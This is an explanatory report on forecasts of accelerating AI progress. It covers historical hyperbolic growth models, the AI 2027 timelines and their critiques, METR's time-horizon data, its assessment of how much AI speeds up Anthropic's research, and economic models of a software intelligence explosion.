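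In *Doomsday Friday*, published on the day of the predicted doomsday, Pielke (2026) attributed the slowdown in population growth to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarizes the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse's argument that the way a model is built limits the results it can produce, which he illustrates with the 1960 paper. Von Foerster's equation has a singularity for every positive value of k. Slower historical growth would have moved the date later, but no set of population estimates could have removed the singularity. The fit was therefore evidence of when the population would become infinite if the formula held, but not that the formula would hold.

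The economist Javier Birchenall similarly criticizes von Foerster for treating a temporary pattern as a universal law. He thinks the warning applies both to forecasts of falling population and to AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

### Extending the curve to economic output

Ediev thinks the good historical fit may reflect real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, and the knowledge helps more people survive. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of feedback in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

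Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everybody can then use the invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population. He also assumed that, for most of history, any rise in output fed additional people until income per person had fallen back to subsistence level. On a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × N^α

where A is the level of technology, and α is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the last. If output per person stays at subsistence level, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The growth rate of the population is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of technology, which is itself proportional to N. As a result, dN/dt is proportional to N². The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly the value in von Foerster's fit.

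Kremer found that population estimates going back a million years broadly followed this pattern until the second half of the twentieth century. He also had evidence that didn't depend on a fitted curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World, and by about 1500 the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology, as the model predicts. Kremer also allowed for people having fewer children once they became rich enough, which keeps the model's population from going to infinity.

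That leaves open whether output could keep accelerating, since a richer society can spend more on research even if its population stops growing. David Roodman examined this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Because of the shocks, the equation gives a range of possible futures, and in the median case output goes to infinity in 2047.

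Roodman took the result as a sign that his equation left something out, such as the natural resources an economy uses up, and didn't expect output to become infinite. He also thought the long-run record gave little reason to expect steady growth. He acknowledged that output in recent decades had grown more slowly than his equation implied. Similarly, the population growth rate fell below the rate implied by the population curve long before population itself fell below the curve.

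The researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that population figures for the distant past are little better than guesses. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because they usually come from multiplying those population figures by an assumed income near subsistence level.

Suppose historians estimate that a region had 5 million people in 5000 BC and 20 million two thousand years later. The population would have grown by an average of about 0.07% a year. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the population might have grown sixteenfold, at about 0.14% a year, or not at all. Testing for hyperbolic growth requires knowing how the growth rate changed from one period to the next, and estimates this uncertain can't show that.

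Without the ancient data, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the last few centuries. Garfinkel thought a single large change around the Industrial Revolution, from slow exponential growth to faster exponential growth, could explain those centuries about as well as a hyperbola could. On that view, nothing in the record points to a singularity. Roodman's singularity date is two decades away, so nobody can check it yet, but Garfinkel's objection is a good reason to put little weight on it.

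### The curve behind *AI 2027*

AI forecasters have much better data, but some have used a formula with the same property as von Foerster's. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Jurkovic's supporting forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes, until it reached a threshold, which Lifland set at 10 years of work and Jurkovic at six weeks. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

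In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal reports that a Reddit user tested the forecast by cutting the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The starting point matters so little because later doublings take almost no time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon takes about 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to 10 working years, which is 16 doublings. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but less than 8 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those extra doublings would take more than 13 years.

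The time until the singularity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, whatever the starting horizon. These two numbers therefore largely determine the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the singularity between 25 and 90 months after the start. They fixed the reduction at exactly 10%. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, that puts the singularity at 45 months, but a 5% reduction would put it at 90 months and a 20% reduction at 22.5. According to the critique, they gave no reason for choosing 10% and ignored the uncertainty about it.

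### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted several of these points and rejected others. The nonprofit, which published *AI 2027*, paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing one of them, a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research, moved the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

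The group stood by superexponential growth and said it should have given such growth more than 45% probability. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

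That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how quickly doubling times shrink. It is also more about the scale than the AI, since the group expects only the horizon to curve upwards, while the Epoch index rises in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially.

The second argument is that a 2,000-year task needs few skills that a 1,000-year task doesn't, whereas a two-minute task may need quite different skills from a one-minute task. Titotal doubts this holds for AI, because an amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job usually takes real experience, and models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither side had measurements to settle the question.

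AI Futures Project also argued that people have to plan for the future of AI somehow, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* found the critique useful but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. But a model adds little to judgement if its answer depends mostly on one unexplained number that was itself chosen by judgement.

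### How the 2025 forecast has done

METR's later results allow a rough check of the 10% rule, under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. For February 2026, ten months after the forecast, the rule gives an 80% time horizon of 78 minutes, and a steady doubling time of 4.5 months gives 70 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 70 minutes. For April, the two curves give 1.9 and 1.6 hours, and METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The first result fits both curves and the second is above both, so neither result is enough to confirm the rule. The two curves don't differ by a factor of two until November 2026.

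The chart Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 rose far more steeply. As Naam observes, it showed AI by late 2026 completing tasks that take people months. The chart contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace drawn on the chart, but 1.04 times the pace of a central model run that matched the scenario's speed.

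Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's other predictions for 2025 and estimated that, overall, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

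At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the 65% is an average of very different measures, and it can hide the most important one, the speed-up of AI research. Second Thoughts pointed out that this speed-up had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the higher average. The 17% figure was low partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

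By November 2026 the same measure supported the opposite conclusion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the lead could be much larger or disappear.

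Naam thinks progress is well behind *AI 2027*, because AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than the scenario implied. Both findings can be right, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short jobs, even if it still fails at most long ones. The evidence doesn't support a single verdict that reality is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

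AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly since 2025. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's settings, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
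| The same, after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The later dates came first from fixing mistakes and then from a new model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the move back to mid-2028 only about three months after the new model appeared. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been too slow but reached no strong conclusions.

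The latest dates depend heavily on METR's report. In a newsletter post on these revisions, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He also warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted date a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises behind the most alarming forecasts remain in dispute, and quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much".

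### Forecasts that were too slow

Steady exponential curves have also failed as forecasts. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons were doubling every seven months. A month later, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that OpenAI's newest models were on a faster curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months, followed by a big jump at the start of 2026.

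Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there gives a little over three hours for February 2026. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, well above that.

The seven-month figure was a reasonable average for the years since 2019. As a forecast, it underestimated later progress because companies had changed how they trained models, and a single straight line fitted to the whole period gave too much weight to the older, slower years. Von Foerster's 1960 forecast also failed because the mechanism behind the trend changed, but it predicted growth that was far too fast.

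Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to correct for this. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median because recent progress might be faster. Even so, she predicted only a little over two doublings in the whole year, and Opus 4.6 accounted for more than half of them by early February.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she revised the forecast, guessing that models would pass 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least once and four reliably.

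Cotra also gave a reason why AI time horizons might grow faster than exponentially even if underlying ability grew steadily. People can rarely split an hour of debugging between them, but they can divide a month-long project into parts, and they nearly always divide one that takes several years. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI system that can reliably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She doubted this would work fully, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

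A colleague had suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, which would remove much of this effect. Cotra expected METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to test her new forecast. The suite's 16-hour limit is less than a sixth of the horizon she predicted.

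## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

The forecasters who moved their dates forward in November 2026 did so largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Public test scores measure how fast a company's models improve, but finding out whether the models themselves are the reason for that pace requires information from inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research and development from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their list of the data they saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, which employees were behind which advances, spending on AI agents, and counts of code written. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a fixed range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise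 in measuring acceleration met the team frequently. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR did not expect to find much acceleration. It reasoned that because each advance is harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on adding compute, a marked speed-up would need remarkable growth in some other input. By the end, most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate covered only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear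 standard of success. Some of the team still disagreed with it.

### A steeper line

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later trend rises about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one rose about 15. On AECI, as on Epoch AI's index, a doubled slope means a doubled growth rate.

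METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and was close to 2 in nearly all versions. It fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than they had. Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry trend in November 2025, so catching up within a year would account for roughly four of the 14 extra points.

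METR lists other reasons why 1.9 might be too high. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The index may also miss real progress. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

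### Why METR ruled out compute

Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but steady growth in compute can't make a trend steeper. Suppose that growth in compute used to supply 8 of the 15 points gained each year, and everything else supplied 7. If compute kept growing at the same rate, it would still supply 8 points, so the other inputs would have to supply 21 of the new total of 29, three times as much as before. Compute could explain the change only if its growth rate had risen. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of its work, and it is confident that the rate did not rise.

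Toby Ord points out that total compute can grow steadily while individual models receive it unevenly. Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast, which matches the ratio METR got by a different method using all developers' models. Todd had also suspected in the spring that the Mythos result owed a lot to the size of the run.

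Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company can save up for one big run without spending any faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were simply the part that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

### How METR reached 80%

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though it stresses that this estimate is highly uncertain. METR reached the estimate partly by elimination. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could each have sped up progress for a while, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it doubts they could have sustained the faster pace for a year.

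METR also had some direct evidence. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal, and one said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's figures show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. METR was told that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people.

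The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effects showing up in later models. If so, a speed-up that started in the same month as the new coding ability started too early for that ability to have caused it. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first and AI's share grew later.

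The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's speed of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the speed would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the same 80% share, AI would make progress about 1.2 times as fast if the total speed-up were 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it were 3.

### What Anthropic redacted

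METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. The published version has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

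Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Outsiders can check the speed-up more easily than its cause. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the speed-up against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him it was real.

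### What staff think of their own speed

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are far higher than METR's figure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

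METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had raised similar objections when it reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February. It criticized the staff survey's sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the use of self-reports at all, since METR's own research had shown that people estimate such effects poorly. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

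"Four times as productive" can mean many things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. In April 2026, the essay called a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone who finishes a piece of code in a quarter of the time could honestly answer "four times" without coming close to this standard.

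Earlier figures were also doubted. *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. One participant didn't believe it, because people in METR's trial of AI tools had overestimated how much the tools helped them.

### Trials with software developers

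In 2025 METR ran the best-known controlled test of AI coding tools. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years, and randomly decided for each of their tasks whether they could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

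The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found no longer applies to AI coding tools. The gap between believed and measured speed is the more durable finding. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same ratio, their estimated speedup of 12 times would fall only to 8. Most of the gap between 12 and METR's factor of about 2 must come from the difference between speeding up individuals and speeding up the company's progress.

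A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, all paid $50 an hour. Developers again listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. But METR (2026) found that wider use of AI made this kind of experiment less reliable. Developers may leave out tasks they no longer want to do by hand, and these omissions matter more as AI becomes more useful. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer leaves the first five off the list, the trial will find that AI saves nothing.

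### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, although the company does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

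Even if every line were as good as before, research would not go eight times as fast. Take a project that lasts ten days, with four days of coding, three of waiting for experiments to run, and three of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes half a day, and the project still takes six and a half. In general, if coding takes up a share s of the time and becomes g times as fast, then

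speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/g]

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. The table applies it to the ten-day project. In the last two rows, AI speeds up the deciding as well.

| What AI speeds up | New length | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 2 times | 8 days | 1.25 |
| Coding, 8 times | 6.5 days | 1.5 |
| Coding, instantly | 6 days | 1.7 |
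| Coding 8 times, deciding 2 times | 5 days | 2.0 |
| Coding and deciding, 12 times | 3.6 days | 2.8 |

In the last row, researchers could truthfully report that AI made their own work 12 times as fast, but the project would finish less than three times as fast because the experiments would take just as long to run.

The calculation assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. But researchers can write much more code per project and use it to replace some of their thinking, for example by having Claude try ten ideas where they would once have thought carefully and tried one. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models that allow this substitution to estimate the effect of an eightfold increase in code output. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. He presents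 the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

In one common model of this type, research output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is again the share of a researcher's time spent coding. If s is a third, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If s is a half, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. But if half of the new code is padding, the true increase is fourfold, and with s at a third, output rises to only 1.6 times its original level. The assumption about quality therefore matters about as much as the choice of model.

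*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only some of the relevant labour, new algorithms also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Larger training runs and more data account for the rest.

One illustrative set of weights reproduces that estimate: engineering is 60% of research labour, labour has a weight of 0.7 in finding better algorithms, and better algorithms account for 70% of progress.

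- Research labour speeds up by 1.6^0.6 = 1.33.
- Algorithmic progress speeds up by 1.33^0.7 = 1.22.
- Overall progress speeds up by 1 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 1.15.

The same steps, run backwards, give the productivity gains that METR's result would require. For AI to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast, research labour as a whole would have to be about 2.4 times as productive. If AI helped only with engineering, engineers would have to be more than 4 times as productive. The first figure is in line with Kwa's inference from the code, and both are well below 12. The agreement is loose, since other weights would give other numbers, but it shows that a doubled pace is possible even if the staff's most extreme estimates are wrong.

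### Reactions to the assessment

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions in METR's report matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules.

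Those rules set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is below the threshold but too close to it to settle the matter. Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues ran the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic has since said the same in a filing for its stock-market listing, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Under its own policy, crossing the threshold calls for stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its internal AI development. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

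The report also changed the minds of people who study these risks. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within the next year. Mowshowitz changed his mind less, because about six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

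Part of the sceptics' case is about which kinds of work sped up. Naam argues that benchmark trends are far ahead of what agents can do in real research, but he had to leave Anthropic almost entirely out of his comparison because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. His argument therefore doesn't directly contradict METR's result, which measured progress on well-specified tasks. METR is also uncertain whether messier work has sped up as much.

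### One step or a slope that keeps rising

So far the published scores show a single increase in slope, though a year of data is too short to rule out a slope that keeps rising.

Two histories of Anthropic's progress are easy to construct from METR's numbers. In the first, the pace jumped from 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025 and stayed there, so Anthropic's models gained about 14.5 points in each half of the following year. In the second, the pace climbed evenly from 15 to 43 over the same year, which also averages 29, so the models gained about 11 points in the first half and 18 in the second.

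The two histories differ most in the middle of the year, by only 3.5 points. Claude Mythos Preview appeared at about that time, 5.8 points above an older trend of 13.6 points a year. If Anthropic was on that trend in October 2025, it gained about 12.6 points between then and Mythos Preview, almost exactly halfway between the two predictions. A single score could not have shown which history was right, because the intervals for leading models on Epoch AI's similar index are about six points wide.

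The unreleased models provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased points on METR's graph share dates with public models, and thinks they are other versions of the same underlying systems. Their scores differ from the public models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but not against this combination. In that case, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9 times, and part of the gain happened only once.

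The Opus 5.5 system card estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more, the Haiku 5.5 system card at 1.7, and METR later at 1.9. These estimates don't show that the acceleration is growing. The first was only a lower limit, and METR's is higher than the second because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The rate of AI progress has also nearly doubled before without doubling again. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in 2024, and the record among reasoning models then followed a fairly straight line for two years.

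Rodriguez describes accelerating progress, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving never stopped, the curve would have a mathematical singularity. METR has not reported such a pattern, but it says some growth rates have recently increased further and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. It also can't rule out much faster progress within the next six months.

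## Estimating whether the feedback could sustain itself

Without waiting for more test scores, analysts can estimate how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how many people each patient infects. If the number is above one, they expect the outbreak to grow, even if there are few cases so far. For AI research, the corresponding number is r, the returns to research.

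### Jones's growth law

The usual starting point is a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some pursue the same ideas. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β, which falls as the technology improves unless the research staff grows.

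The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β

This ratio is r. If research effort doubles once a year while the technology doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5. An analyst can therefore estimate r from past growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and let A be the efficiency of their software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Ord substitutes this into Jones's law and gets

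dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law dA/dt = k × A^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β = 1 + β(r − 1)

The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent itself, so the symbol's meaning differs between papers.

### Harder ideas and faster progress

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If those two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into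 8 months.

Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the number of AI researchers doubles. If the number of papers needed triples each time, r is about 0.6, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both examples.

Evidence of diminishing returns is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a β above zero, which all these models already assume, but whether an explosion can occur depends on how β compares with λ.

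An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson imagine that software doubles in one month when AI first automates all AI research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They estimate that this is roughly as fast as leading AI systems improve today with help from growing budgets and better chips. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on.

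### Estimates from past research

To estimate r, researchers first need to know how fast software has improved. They usually track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that by 2019, training a model to match the best image recognition of 2012 took a 44th of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, its study of 231 systems found a halving every 8.4 months.

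They also need to know how fast research effort has grown, which is harder to measure. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same kind of analysis gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

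Most of these estimates are above 1, but they measure something slightly different from what the feedback loop requires. Most track the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the compute needed to run one. The count of authors also ignores changes in the researchers' skill or equipment. Eth and Davidson thought that better use of trained models and entirely new capabilities could each raise r by up to a factor of two, and estimated r at 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past software progress happened while compute was growing quickly. They estimated a 30% to 60% probability of an explosion with fixed hardware.

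### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made these corrections one at a time. They also added compute for experiments to Jones's law, by replacing research labour with

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where α is the weight of labour, which they set at one half. Because only labour grows with better software, r becomes λα/β. The table shows how they got from the image-recognition estimate to their own.

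| Step | Value of r |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and better tools improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and give about a 60% chance that it is above 1. Each step is reasonable, but most of the numbers are judgements, and changing one of them can change whether the estimate is above 1. For example, they cut r from 4 to 3 to account for growth in compute for experiments. If that compute had grown as fast as research labour, and the two had equal weight, their equation would halve r to 2. Applying the remaining steps in the same way would then give about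 0.8. They made a smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those experiments grew along with compute, so researchers could not run more of them.

Even an r of 1.2 produces only a brief acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. In the central case, software progress speeds up eightfold, so the doubling time falls from three months to 11 days. They also assume that r declines to zero as software approaches its limits, about 11 years of progress away at recent rates.

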